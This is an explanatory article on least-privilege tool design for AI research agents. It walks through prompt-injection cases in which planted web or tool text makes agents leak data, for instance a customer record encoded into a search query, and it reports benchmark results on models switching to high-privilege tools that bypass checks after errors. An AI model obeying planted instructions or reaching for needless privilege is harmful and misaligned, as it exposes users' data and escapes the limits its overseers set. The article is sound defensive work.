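# Least-privilege tool design for AI research agents

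## Research agents, planted instructions and the principle of least privilege

An AI research agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools to gather and analyse information, then writes a report. A tool is a function that the model can ask the surrounding program to run, such as a web search or a calculation. Research agents read many pages written by strangers, some of whom plant instructions meant to take control of any agent that reads them. Least-privilege tool design limits what these strangers can gain by giving the agent only the tools its task needs and building each tool so that it can do little else. The principle comes from 1970s computer security, and it applies to language models because they still cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are following.

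### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A second program, the harness, does the rest: it offers the model its tools, checks its calls and runs them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as models that act for a human user by calling tools in a loop. Suppose a user uploads a confidential memo about a planned factory and asks which permits similar factories in Denmark have needed. One run might go like this:

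1. The harness sends the model a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a description of each tool, the memo and the question.
2. The model writes a short structured request that names the search tool and gives a query about Danish factory permits. At this point nobody has searched for anything.
3. The harness confirms that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form. It runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes more.
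4. The model requests one of the pages in the results. The harness downloads the page and adds its text to the context too.
5. The model writes the report instead of another request, and the loop ends.

By the last step, the context holds the developer's instructions, the memo, the question and a stranger's web page in one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the model generates its next action from the whole sequence, and no hard barrier keeps the web page from influencing that action. If the page contains an instruction for AI systems to put the user's documents into their next search query, the model may follow it.

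In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads to make it act on the attacker's behalf. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term and, as he explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), named it after SQL injection, an older flaw in which a database runs text that a visitor typed as if it were part of the programmer's command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model directly into producing text that its vendor forbids. A developer who confuses the two may dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor, when the likely victim is the developer's own user.

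Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, trace both kinds of injection to the basic design of digital computers, which store code and data in the same memory, so that a program can treat one as the other. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent safeguard because they receive instructions and material in the same stream of text.

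Agents need some of the instructions they find in content, so training a model to ignore all of them would not be a good fix either. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent discovers that the issue depends on a second one and sensibly decides to summarise both. Tool documentation also comes from outside and has to influence what an agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful changes of course from harmful ones by where the text that prompted the change came from and how much it changes the task. Current agents have trouble establishing where text came from.

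The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can do, is fairly narrow. The attacker can write pages that the agent may read, including comments and forum posts on otherwise trustworthy sites, but cannot change the system prompt, the tool definitions or the harness. The user is honest. It is prudent to also assume that the attacker can try many times and knows roughly which tools the agent has, since a widely used design rarely stays secret.

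Zhang and colleagues assume a stronger adversary, who may also control the tools. In their example, a compromised flight-search service sends a travel agent program a planted instruction to authorise a $500 payment. That danger is real where users connect third-party tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which servers offer tools to AI agents. Leaving compromised tools out of the threat model makes the problem smaller, but less than one might hope, because a search tool that works as intended still returns text written by other people, including attackers.

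### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the authority its present task requires. Zhang and colleagues take it from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who set out eight design principles for secure computer systems in 1975. The rule limits damage, because a program with few privileges can do little harm when something goes wrong. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to inspect when someone misuses a privilege. These benefits don't depend on the program being hostile, so the rule suits a model well when it is trying to help its user but has misread the situation.

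Two of the other principles recur in tool design. Complete mediation means checking every access, even late in a session that began harmlessly. Fail-safe defaults means refusing anything the designer has not expressly permitted. An allowlist applies this principle by listing permitted values, such as web domains, and refusing everything else.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, its developer picks permissions from a set list, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to read. Its task is given in everyday language and may change from one message to the next, so its proper privileges can't be determined until the task is known. Research agents are probably one of the easier cases, because their tasks differ enormously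 in subject but not much in kind. A designer can say in advance that nearly all of them consist of searching, reading, calculating and writing.

The confused deputy, a second old idea, explains why authority matters so much here. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a system directory. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory, where the statistics file was kept. The directory also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite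 the billing records because it had permission to write there.

The user apparently had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right to carry out the user's request. Hardy attributes this to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", its invoker and its licence, with no way to specify which one a particular write relied on.

Hardy also considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could check for the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the list whenever another was added. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to the directory, but some users might have legitimate access to it. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of two authorities to use, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that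 both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, the user would supply another for the debugging output, and the compiler could not use one in place of the other.

The code that wrote the debugging output in the story was correct when it was written. It became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler a new privilege for an unrelated and reasonable purpose. Adding a tool to an agent can make its existing tools unsafe in the same way. Reading web pages may be harmless until the agent also gains access to the user's mailbox, even if nobody changes the page reader's code.

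An agent that reads strangers' text while holding its user's authority is a deputy of this kind. It can open the user's files and perhaps log in to the user's accounts, and it follows text, some of which the attacker wrote. The security company Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) makes the same connection and predicts that web agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates". If anything, the agent is in a worse position than the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could in principle attach the right authority to each. A model has no such separate lines of code, so when it requests a file, the request does not show whether the user's question or a paragraph on a web page prompted it.

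### Three conditions for a leak

Willison gives the most widely used test for when this confusion can lead to data theft. An attacker can steal information through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. The third item is an outward channel, meaning any way the agent's actions can carry information to someone outside.

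A research agent meets these conditions more easily than it seems to. The user's question may be its only private data, but a question can reveal a planned acquisition or an illness, and many users also upload documents. The agent meets the second condition by definition. It can meet the third even without email or a messaging tool, because the text of a search query goes to a search company and a requested web address goes to whoever runs that site. Willison calls the possible channels "almost limitless" and includes image loading and links that the user later clicks.

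Several products have failed in this way. An agent using GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish a proposed code change that exposed what it had found there. One set of tools therefore supplied all three conditions. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let planted instructions extract data without any action by the user. Willison lists more than a dozen further cases from 2023 to 2025 and notes that vendors usually fixed the problem by locking down the outward channel. This kept the model from sending data out but left it as susceptible to planted instructions as before.

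The test covers only data leaks. If an agent can make payments, a planted instruction can cause damage through the payment tool even when the agent has no access to private documents. A page can also distort the agent's report even if the agent cannot send data out. Breaking one of the three conditions stops data theft but does not prevent these other harms.

### Refusing, blocking and leaving out

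Suppose a page tells the agent to send the factory memo to an outside address. Three things can prevent this. The model may recognise the instruction as planted and decline to follow it. If the model tries to follow it, a check in the harness may block the call, for instance because the address is not on an allowlist. Or the agent may have no tool that could send the memo, in which case the harness has nothing to run even if the page persuades the model.

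When refusal works, the user loses nothing, but it isn't guaranteed to work. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a guard that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. They argue that attackers will look for the remaining 1% and can use search and optimisation techniques to find it. No one can prove that a model will always enforce a policy. Willison similarly objects to commercial filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

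A check written as ordinary code behaves the same way every time in the cases its rule covers, but it is only as good as that rule. Checks that rely on a second language model or on the user approving each step are probabilistic, though in different ways. Christodorescu and colleagues list human weakness among the causes of a successful attack on ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's browser agent.

Leaving the tool out is the most dependable of the three approaches but also the bluntest, because it prevents the agent from doing the legitimate version of the task too. It also does nothing to prevent misuse of the remaining tools. As a compromise, some designs include a tool but remove it once the agent has read untrusted text.

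### How often models still obey

The case for going beyond refusal depends on how often refusal fails, and that rate has fallen quickly. Vendors distinguish direct injection, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive in material that a tool supplies. Only indirect injection fits the threat model here, and it is harder to stop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's August 2026 tests of its GPT-5.6 models, indirect attacks succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the model. Direct attacks on the Sol version, written by an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI reported on October 7 that the later GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according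 to Cross, which means that 2.87% of indirect attacks, or about one in 35, succeeded.

Anthropic's recent figures are lower, but they come from different tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 129 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even if future attackers are no more inventive than the testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, reports similar or better performance than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes, but also reports that the new model was more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in at least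 some conditions. The exact percentages will date quickly, since Anthropic has already released newer models, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the single-attempt rate in a Gray Swan benchmark was 4.7%, so the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in The Decoder, gives the measured rates as 33.6% and 63%. Attempts are evidently not independent, presumably because some attacks keep failing for the same reason, but repeated attempts still make success much more likely.

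The agent's environment can matter as much as the model. In February 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat summarised. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attacks using planted instructions succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Newer models would surely do better, but such a wide gap within one model suggests that designers may gain more by limiting what the agent can see and do than by waiting for the next release.

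These percentages don't measure a given user's chance of suffering a breach. TechRepublic makes this point about OpenAI's figures, which count successful attempts in test environments, whereas most web pages contain no attack. But one planted page can target every agent that reads it, and at a success rate of 2.87%, about 29 of every thousand readings would result in an agent following the planted instructions. Designers should therefore plan for runs in which the model obeys, when the harm depends on which tools the harness will execute.

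## Deciding which tools a research task needs

Since some planted instructions will get past the model, the tool list largely determines how much harm they can do. It is tempting to start with every tool that might come in useful and remove the ones that look dangerous. It is safer to start with an empty list and add a tool only when the task needs it. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the operations the task requires, without naming any tools.
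2. Find the narrowest tool that performs each operation.
3. Rate how much harm each tool could do.
4. Remove the tools one at a time and measure whether the agent still does the task well.
5. Write down a reason for every tool that stays.

### A supplier comparison

Suppose a manufacturer wants an assistant that compares suppliers, using the public web and the company's purchase records. A purchasing manager might ask which of three bolt suppliers should get next year's contract. A good answer would combine public information, such as certifications, recalls and signs of financial trouble, with the prices the company has paid and how often each supplier delivered late.

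This case is fairly hard to secure. The company's negotiated prices are confidential, and the suppliers write many of the pages that the assistant will read. The suppliers therefore have the best opportunity to plant instructions, and they also have a motive, either to learn what their rivals charge or to tilt the comparison in their favour.

The task requires five operations: finding pages about a supplier, reading them, retrieving past orders, calculating figures such as the average price and the share of late deliveries, and writing up the comparison. It does not involve contacting suppliers, placing orders or changing records. If the company later wants the assistant to request quotes, that is a new task, and the developer should repeat the procedure.

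For the second step, Google's guidance for Android app developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, recommends single-purpose tools over open-ended ones. For example, a tool that reads one type of user setting is better than one that can run any shell command. Likewise, the supplier assistant needs a lookup that takes a supplier and a date range and returns the matching orders, rather than a connection to the purchase database. Writing up the comparison needs no tool, because the model's last message is the report and the harness can save it.

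### Rating the risk of each tool

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, rate tools by asking whether someone can undo the action, whether outsiders can observe it, and whether it transfers anything of value. They use three tiers:

- **Low:** the tool only reads, or its effects stay within the agent's own working state. Examples are searching and summarising.
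- **Medium:** the tool changes the user's data, but the change is reversible or affects little. Examples are drafting an email and moving a file.
- **High:** the action is irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfers value. Examples are sending an email, deleting a file and making a payment.

A tool on the border between two tiers gets the higher rating. Iyer and Suresh Babu reason that rating a tool too high only adds an authorisation step, while rating it too low can expose a dangerous one. Two annotators who independently rated the 100 tools in Iyer and Suresh Babu's benchmark disagreed on borderline cases, such as whether updating a calendar event is high-risk when the event is a legal deadline.

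The rubric needs some adjustment for research agents. Iyer and Suresh Babu rate search tools as low-risk, which is reasonable in their benchmark, where the tools search the user's own email, calendar and files. But outsiders can see what an agent sends in web searches and page requests, even though the tools only read. The rule for borderline cases therefore puts these tools in the high tier whenever the agent holds anything confidential.

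OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* contains the same tension. It says that human approval of search and fetch calls adds little because both are read-only, but it also gives an example in which a planted instruction gets the model to copy a customer record into its next search query.

A tool's risk depends on the agent's other tools and the data it can access. A web search can belong in the same tier as a bank transfer, but not when the agent handles only public data. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that rating tools one at a time misses this, since a tool that is harmless alone can be dangerous in combination with others. After rating the tools individually, a designer should check the whole list against Willison's three conditions for a leak.

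The table below applies the first three steps to ten candidate tools for the supplier assistant. One of them accepts free-form queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. Keeping a tool with a high rating requires a stronger reason.

| Candidate tool | Operation it would serve | Risk | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Finding pages about suppliers | High: the search company sees each query | Keep | Nothing narrower can find pages that nobody has listed in advance |
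| Fetching any web address | Reading those pages | High: the site's owner sees the address | Narrow | Restrict the addresses that the tool accepts |
| Running code with network access | Calculating prices and delays | High: the code can send data anywhere | Narrow | Run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without network access or credentials |
| Free SQL queries | Retrieving past orders | High: some queries delete records | Narrow | Offer a lookup by supplier and date |
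| Searching the shared drive | None | Low: it only reads | Drop | It adds confidential documents that the comparison doesn't use |
| Writing files | Saving the report | Medium: it may overwrite a file | Drop | The harness can save the model's last message |
| Sending email | None | High: outsiders receive the message | Drop | The manager reads the report directly and can write to suppliers |
| Controlling a browser | Reading pages that need clicks or a login | High: it can submit forms | Drop | Fetching covers most public pages, and the manager can supply others |
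| Running shell commands | Calculating | High: a command can delete files | Drop | The sandbox covers this |
| Creating purchase orders | None | High: it commits the company's money | Drop | The manager places orders |

The four remaining tools are web search, restricted page fetching, an order lookup and a sandbox for calculations. The shared drive is excluded despite its low rating because no operation on the list uses it and it would give an attacker more to steal.

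The remaining tools meet all three of Willison's conditions. The lookup returns private data, strangers write the web pages, and searches and page requests go outside the company. OpenAI suggests splitting such work into two runs, one that searches the web without private data and another that reads the private data without web access. This would suit the supplier question when the manager names the suppliers in advance. It would work less well when the records should guide the search, for instance when late deliveries in spring are a reason to look for a strike at the supplier's factory.

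### Tool sets of existing research agents

Existing research agents work with similar lists. Until July 2026, OpenAI offered developers two research models, o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research. Each request had to include at least one data source (web search, file search or an MCP server), and the developer could add a code interpreter for analysis. MCP servers had to provide a search tool and a tool for fetching documents. The models did not support general function calling, which lets developers define their own tools, so a developer could not simply add an email tool.

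That restriction no longer holds. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for both models and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists support for function calling, a shell, file patching and computer control, as well as web search, file search, MCP and a code interpreter. Developers can still limit the new model to the old tool set, but they now have to set that limit themselves.

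OpenAI's own product is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, it can search the public web, read uploaded files and use the read actions of connected apps such as Google Drive, but not their write actions. Users can also limit the research to websites they name. However, eligible connected apps are available automatically when their permissions allow it, so someone who connected Google Drive for another purpose may unintentionally make it available for a supplier comparison. For the related ChatGPT agent, OpenAI advises users to enable only the apps that the current task needs.

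Agents in research papers have short tool lists too. *VeriTrace* (2026) uses one commercial service for web search and another for reading pages. *MARS* (2025) uses Google Search, Google Scholar and Python. The custom agent in *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark for answering questions from US Treasury bulletins, has web search, Python and functions for searching and reading files. The file functions do roughly what common shell commands do, but they run in a sandbox and the agent never gets a shell. These lists are evidence that an agent can do research without tools for sending messages or making payments, though the designers may well have chosen them for simplicity, not security.

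Efficiency can be a reason to combine tools that least privilege would keep separate. *OpenSaC* (2026) describes the conventional design, in which a model alternates between reasoning and single search or page-reading calls, and proposes grouping many of these calls into programs. The model then doesn't have to read every intermediate result. But the programs need a code tool that can reach the search service, so the same tool can run calculations and send data out. The supplier assistant keeps those two abilities separate.

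### Removing tools and measuring again

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a system and measure what changes. To ablate the supplier assistant's tools, a developer would collect questions with known good answers, run the assistant several times on each, then remove one tool and repeat the runs. The questions should include the unusual ones that someone wanted the tool for. Otherwise, a tool that is rarely needed but very important will look useless. If the success rate doesn't fall without the tool, the developer can remove it.

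Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, varied the sources available to agents that repair faulty software. The sources were error logs, the developers' chat and their task tickets. Out of 25 tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 8 with all three sources, 9 with only the logs and 6 with none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9, 9 and 5 respectively. Another model judged individual tool calls and labeled 42 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 49 chat lookups unhelpful.

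This result is attractive for security because many people write in chats and tickets, and the agents apparently did just as well without them. But with only 25 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of nearly ten percentage points, so the drop in success from removing the logs could be chance, and the chat could have a modest benefit that went undetected.

A larger sample would not fix a second problem, which is that most tools both do something and show the agent something. Removing the tool takes away both. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, examined an agent that answers questions from databases. One of its tools translated structured requests into SQL, and this SQL was also the only place where the agent could see the real names of tables and columns. They ran 332 tasks with the translator, without it, and with a read-only lookup that revealed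 the names but translated nothing. If S is the success rate in each condition, the total effect of the translator splits in two:

S(translator) − S(nothing) = [S(translator) − S(lookup)] + [S(lookup) − S(nothing)]

Comparing the translator with the lookup measures what translation adds, and comparing the lookup with neither tool measures what seeing the names adds. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on databases in Google's BigQuery service, seeing the names raised performance by 24.9 percentage points, but using the translator instead of the lookup lowered it by 18.3. Removing the translator therefore lowered performance by only 6.6 points, which was not statistically significant. A developer who ran only that test might have concluded that the tool hardly mattered.

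An ablation can also make a replaceable tool look indispensable. Without the translator, Gemini solved 76.8% of tasks on databases whose column names were easy to guess, and only 22.2% after Khoeurn and colleagues replaced all the names with meaningless codes. That drop made the translator seem essential, but the lookup outperformed it in all eight settings they tested, significantly so in six.

A developer who wants the least privilege should compare three versions of the agent: one with the broad tool, one with a narrow replacement and one with neither. If the supplier assistant does badly without any access to the purchase database, that shows it needs the records, but it may not need SQL to get them.

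There is little evidence about which tools web research agents need. The most direct test is in *MARS*, whose agent answered 2,154 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. It got 7.38% right with all three tools, 6.72% without Google Scholar, 6.21% without Python and 5.99% without Google Search. Removing Python lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in mathematics, 1.0 in physics and 3.6 in the humanities, where calculation should hardly matter. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that Python matters most for mathematics and physics.

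Much of this variation is probably noise, especially since the agent ran Python only about once every twenty questions. The model also has only 7 billion parameters, and its scores are so low that a tool's contribution is hard to detect.

There seem to be no ablations of page fetching. *VeriTrace* includes four ablations, but they all change how the agent organises its reasoning, not the search service or the page reader. *MARS* comes somewhat closer by removing a separate component that condenses web pages before the main model reads them. This lowered the score to 5.47%, a larger drop than removing any single tool caused. The result suggests that the form in which pages reach the model matters, but it doesn't show how well the agent would do on search results alone. The reason to include page fetching is mostly common sense, since search results usually contain only short extracts. A developer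 who suspects that extracts are enough for a particular task could test whether they are.

The last step is to record why each remaining tool was kept. A useful entry includes the operation the tool serves, its risk rating, the measured effect of removing it and what the decision assumes about the other tools. For example, the entry for page fetching might note that the assistant has no access to anyone's mailbox. A new privilege can make a correct program dangerous, as it did with the compiler in Hardy's story, so anyone who later wants to add email can use these entries to find which decisions to reopen. The measurements also need repeating when the model changes, since a newer model may not need a tool that the older one relied on.

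### Accuracy and the number of tools

Agents with very long tool lists seem to become more accurate when given fewer tools, so for them least privilege would involve no trade-off. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the descriptions of 120 tools for managing cloud networks took up more than 166,000 tokens for some models, and Qwen3-MAX needed over 100 seconds to choose a tool and write its arguments. As tool descriptions filled more of the context, wrong choices became more common and the share of requests that produced no tool call rose from 8% to 19%. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that enlarging a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not consistently improve performance and sometimes reduced it, partly because near-duplicates crowded out the right tool.

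Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, found that the length of the tool list affects accuracy even when the list is short. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time when a separate program adjusted the length of the list to each query, and 87.1% when it always saw five tools. The gap widened to 76.8% against 60.9% on queries where the right tool was on the list but not at the top. With 370 tools to choose from, lists averaging about seven tools included the right one almost as often as lists of fifty (90.3% against 90.8%).

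Giving a model fewer tools does not always improve its performance. *InData* (2025) gave models either 100 data-analysis tools or only the ones that a verified solution had used. Smaller models did better with the short list, but large models did better with all 100. *ToolDreamer* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 performed about equally well with anywhere from 10 to 128 tools. Qwen3 also performed about equally well with up to 50 tools, but ran out of context with more.

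Most of these experiments involve choosing from dozens or hundreds of tools, whereas the developer of the supplier assistant is deciding whether to give it four or ten. With so few tools, the effect on accuracy is probably small and could go either way, so security has to be the reason for choosing the shorter list.

Choosing tools by relevance doesn't protect an agent from planted instructions. Iyer and Suresh Babu simulated a worst-case agent that obeys any planted instruction whose tool it can see. The agent completed every legitimate task and carried out every planted instruction, both with all 100 tools visible and with only the ten whose descriptions best matched the request. The shorter list cut the average number of visible medium- and high-risk tools from 26 to 2.7, but the one the attacker wanted was still among them. A tool for sending email, for example, closely matches a request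 to summarise an email. Iyer and Suresh Babu propose hiding such tools until a trusted step authorises their use.

### Offering broad tools and trusting the model

A developer might object that a capable model makes this narrowing unnecessary. The supplier assistant could have a browser, a shell and full database access, and it would usually use the least powerful tool that works if told to. Skipping the narrowing would save engineering work and keep the broad tools available when the narrow ones fail.

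Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how well models make this choice. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and infrastructure. Each has a task and six tools, any of which can complete it alone. Three tools are ordinary, and three have more privilege than the task needs, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip an approval step. Two models and then human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient, since otherwise choosing a stronger one might be sensible.

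The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a retry succeeds. Yang and colleagues counted the scenarios in which a model used a high-privilege tool within five turns and before trying every ordinary tool. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small open-weight models had the highest rates, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%, and the breakdown by type of risk implies a rate of 2.6% (14 scenarios) for Sonnet 4.6. For the type of risk closest to research, reading more data than the task requires, rates ranged from 1.0% for Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B.

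Models used high-privilege tools unnecessarily much more often after ordinary tools returned errors. GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In one scenario, Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. When the ordinary enrolment tool returned a temporary error, the model switched to an administrative tool that bypasses the usual checks, although it could have tried again or used either of two other ordinary tools.

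This pattern matters for research agents because web pages often time out or block automated visitors. A supplier assistant with both a page fetcher and a full browser would regularly hit these errors, and each time it could switch to the browser.

Yang and colleagues told models in the system prompt to prefer low-privilege tools and to retry at the same privilege level before trying a higher one. This reduced unnecessary privilege use in the three Qwen3 models they tested, but the effect weakened after failed calls, when the models most needed the guidance.

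General safety training did not solve the problem either. A method called AgentAlign cut Ministral-8B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's rate of unnecessary privilege fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests is apparently a different skill from avoiding unnecessary privilege when choosing among permitted tools.

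Training aimed at this choice worked better. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned models on examples of good tool choices, then used reinforcement learning to reward finishing with ordinary tools and penalise switching to higher-privilege ones too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests. The best result, from a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before acting, was 18.9%, still almost one scenario in five. The training scenarios also followed the same design as the test.

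Many of the tested models are outdated. OpenAI shut down the coding version of GPT-5.2 in July 2026 and the chat version in August, and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol instead. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 came out after Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Qwen3.7 came out after the tested Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Current models would probably do better. The benchmark is also harsh, since every ordinary tool fails once and half of the available tools are too powerful. GPT-5.2 made a bad choice in less than 1% of scenarios before any error occurred, so the objection is close to right for a good model when there are no errors.

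However, ToolPrivBench measures which tools models choose when nobody is trying to influence them, whereas an attacker can plant an instruction to use the broad tool. The model's preference for narrow tools then protects the user only if the model also resists the injection, and the tools were restricted because models sometimes don't. If the harness offers no browser, the assistant can't use one, even if a supplier's page contains an instruction to do so. Without a browser, it also can't read some legitimate pages, so it should list these in its report for the manager to open.

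## Web search: what the query reveals

Nearly every research agent, including the supplier assistant, needs web search, but every query sends text to an outside service. That text can reveal private information whether an attacker has steered the agent or the agent is working as intended.

### The path of a query

Suppose the assistant has looked up a bolt supplier's recent orders, and the manager asks whether the supplier is in financial trouble. The model writes a short query, the search service returns titles, web addresses and brief extracts, and the model often follows up with a narrower query. The model writes each query from its whole context, so a query can include details from the purchase records as well as words from the manager's question.

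In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a biotech researcher asks about cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reading the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". It may also draw on saved memories and share the user's approximate location. OpenAI withholds the user's IP address and account information from outside search providers.

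Microsoft similarly removes user and company identifiers before its Copilot assistant sends a query to the Bing search engine, and Copilot never sends whole documents. But a query can be revealing even without its sender's name. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks Copilot to summarise an internal strategy document and check whether a company called Fabrikam has announced a similar approach. Copilot identifies clean energy policy as a major theme and searches for "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements". In another, an employee asks what a colleague decided about shipping a product, and Copilot sends Bing the names of the colleague and the product, even though the web has nothing relevant.

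The search provider sees the full text of each query, as does any proxy or logging service between it and the agent. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats such passive observers, who only watch what the agent sends out, as a separate class of attacker. Encryption hides the query's text from an internet provider, but the provider can still work out which domains the agent visits and when, as *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) explains.

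Contracts limit what a search provider may do with queries, though not always as much as customers might assume. Microsoft promises not to use Copilot's queries to improve Bing, build advertising profiles or train foundation models. However, its usual data protection addendum and its commitments on US health privacy law and keeping data within the EU do not apply to these queries.

Queries can also reach people who were never meant to see them. In 2025 the consultant Jason Packer found what looked like ChatGPT users' prompts in Google Search Console, which shows website owners the searches in which their pages appeared. TechSpot reports that a bug had apparently exposed the prompts, and that OpenAI said only a small number of queries leaked. Heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed an error but did not directly confirm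 that it had forwarded prompts to Google.

### A customer record in a search query

OpenAI's developer guide shows how an attacker could exploit this channel. A company builds an agent that assesses potential customers. The agent reads a customer record, including a name and an email address, through an MCP server and then searches the web for background on the customer's company. One of the results is an attacker's page with instructions hidden from human visitors. The model's next search query contains an ordinary phrase about the company's valuation, followed by the URL-encoded customer record.

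Every call in this example only reads. A permission system that allows reading and blocks writing would therefore have let all of them through.

OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the attacker would collect the query, which ordinarily goes to the search company and not to the attacker's website. The search tool may also be able to open pages, as OpenAI's can, so a planted instruction could make it request an address that contains the record. Or the attacker may run the search service. OpenAI warns that a hostile MCP server could return no results and ask the model to include all the customer's details in its next search. A designer should therefore check what a "search" tool can do and who operates it.

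### How harmless queries add up

An agent can leak private information through its search queries even when nobody attacks it. The most detailed evidence comes from *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark named after the mosaic effect, in which individually harmless pieces of information become revealing when combined.

The benchmark has 1,001 chains of questions, in which each answer supplies a detail that the next question needs. Of these chains, 790 mix private company documents with public web pages. The private documents are synthetic and belong to three companies, and the web pages come from a fixed collection. The agent plans its searches, chooses which documents to read, reads them, and then either answers or searches again.

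A second language model plays the observer. It sees the agent's web queries in order, but not the private documents, the agent's reasoning or its answers. Gurung and colleagues measure three levels of leakage:

- **Intent leakage:** the observer can work out which questions the agent is researching.
- **Answer leakage:** the observer can answer a question about the private documents when given that question.
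- **Full-information leakage:** the observer can state a true private fact without any such prompting.

The main measure, privacy leakage, is the share of runs in which the observer gets at least one private answer or claim fully or partly right. Guessing the agent's intent does not count.

In one example, internal documents at a retailer called Lee's Market show that its online traffic grew by 15% in 2020. The agent first searches the web twice for the retailer's traffic growth that year. These queries reveal the question but not the answer, which the agent then finds in an internal document. The next question concerns a public source and depends on that figure, so the third query contains "15%" but has no obvious connection to Lee's Market. An observer who sees all three queries can guess that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%.

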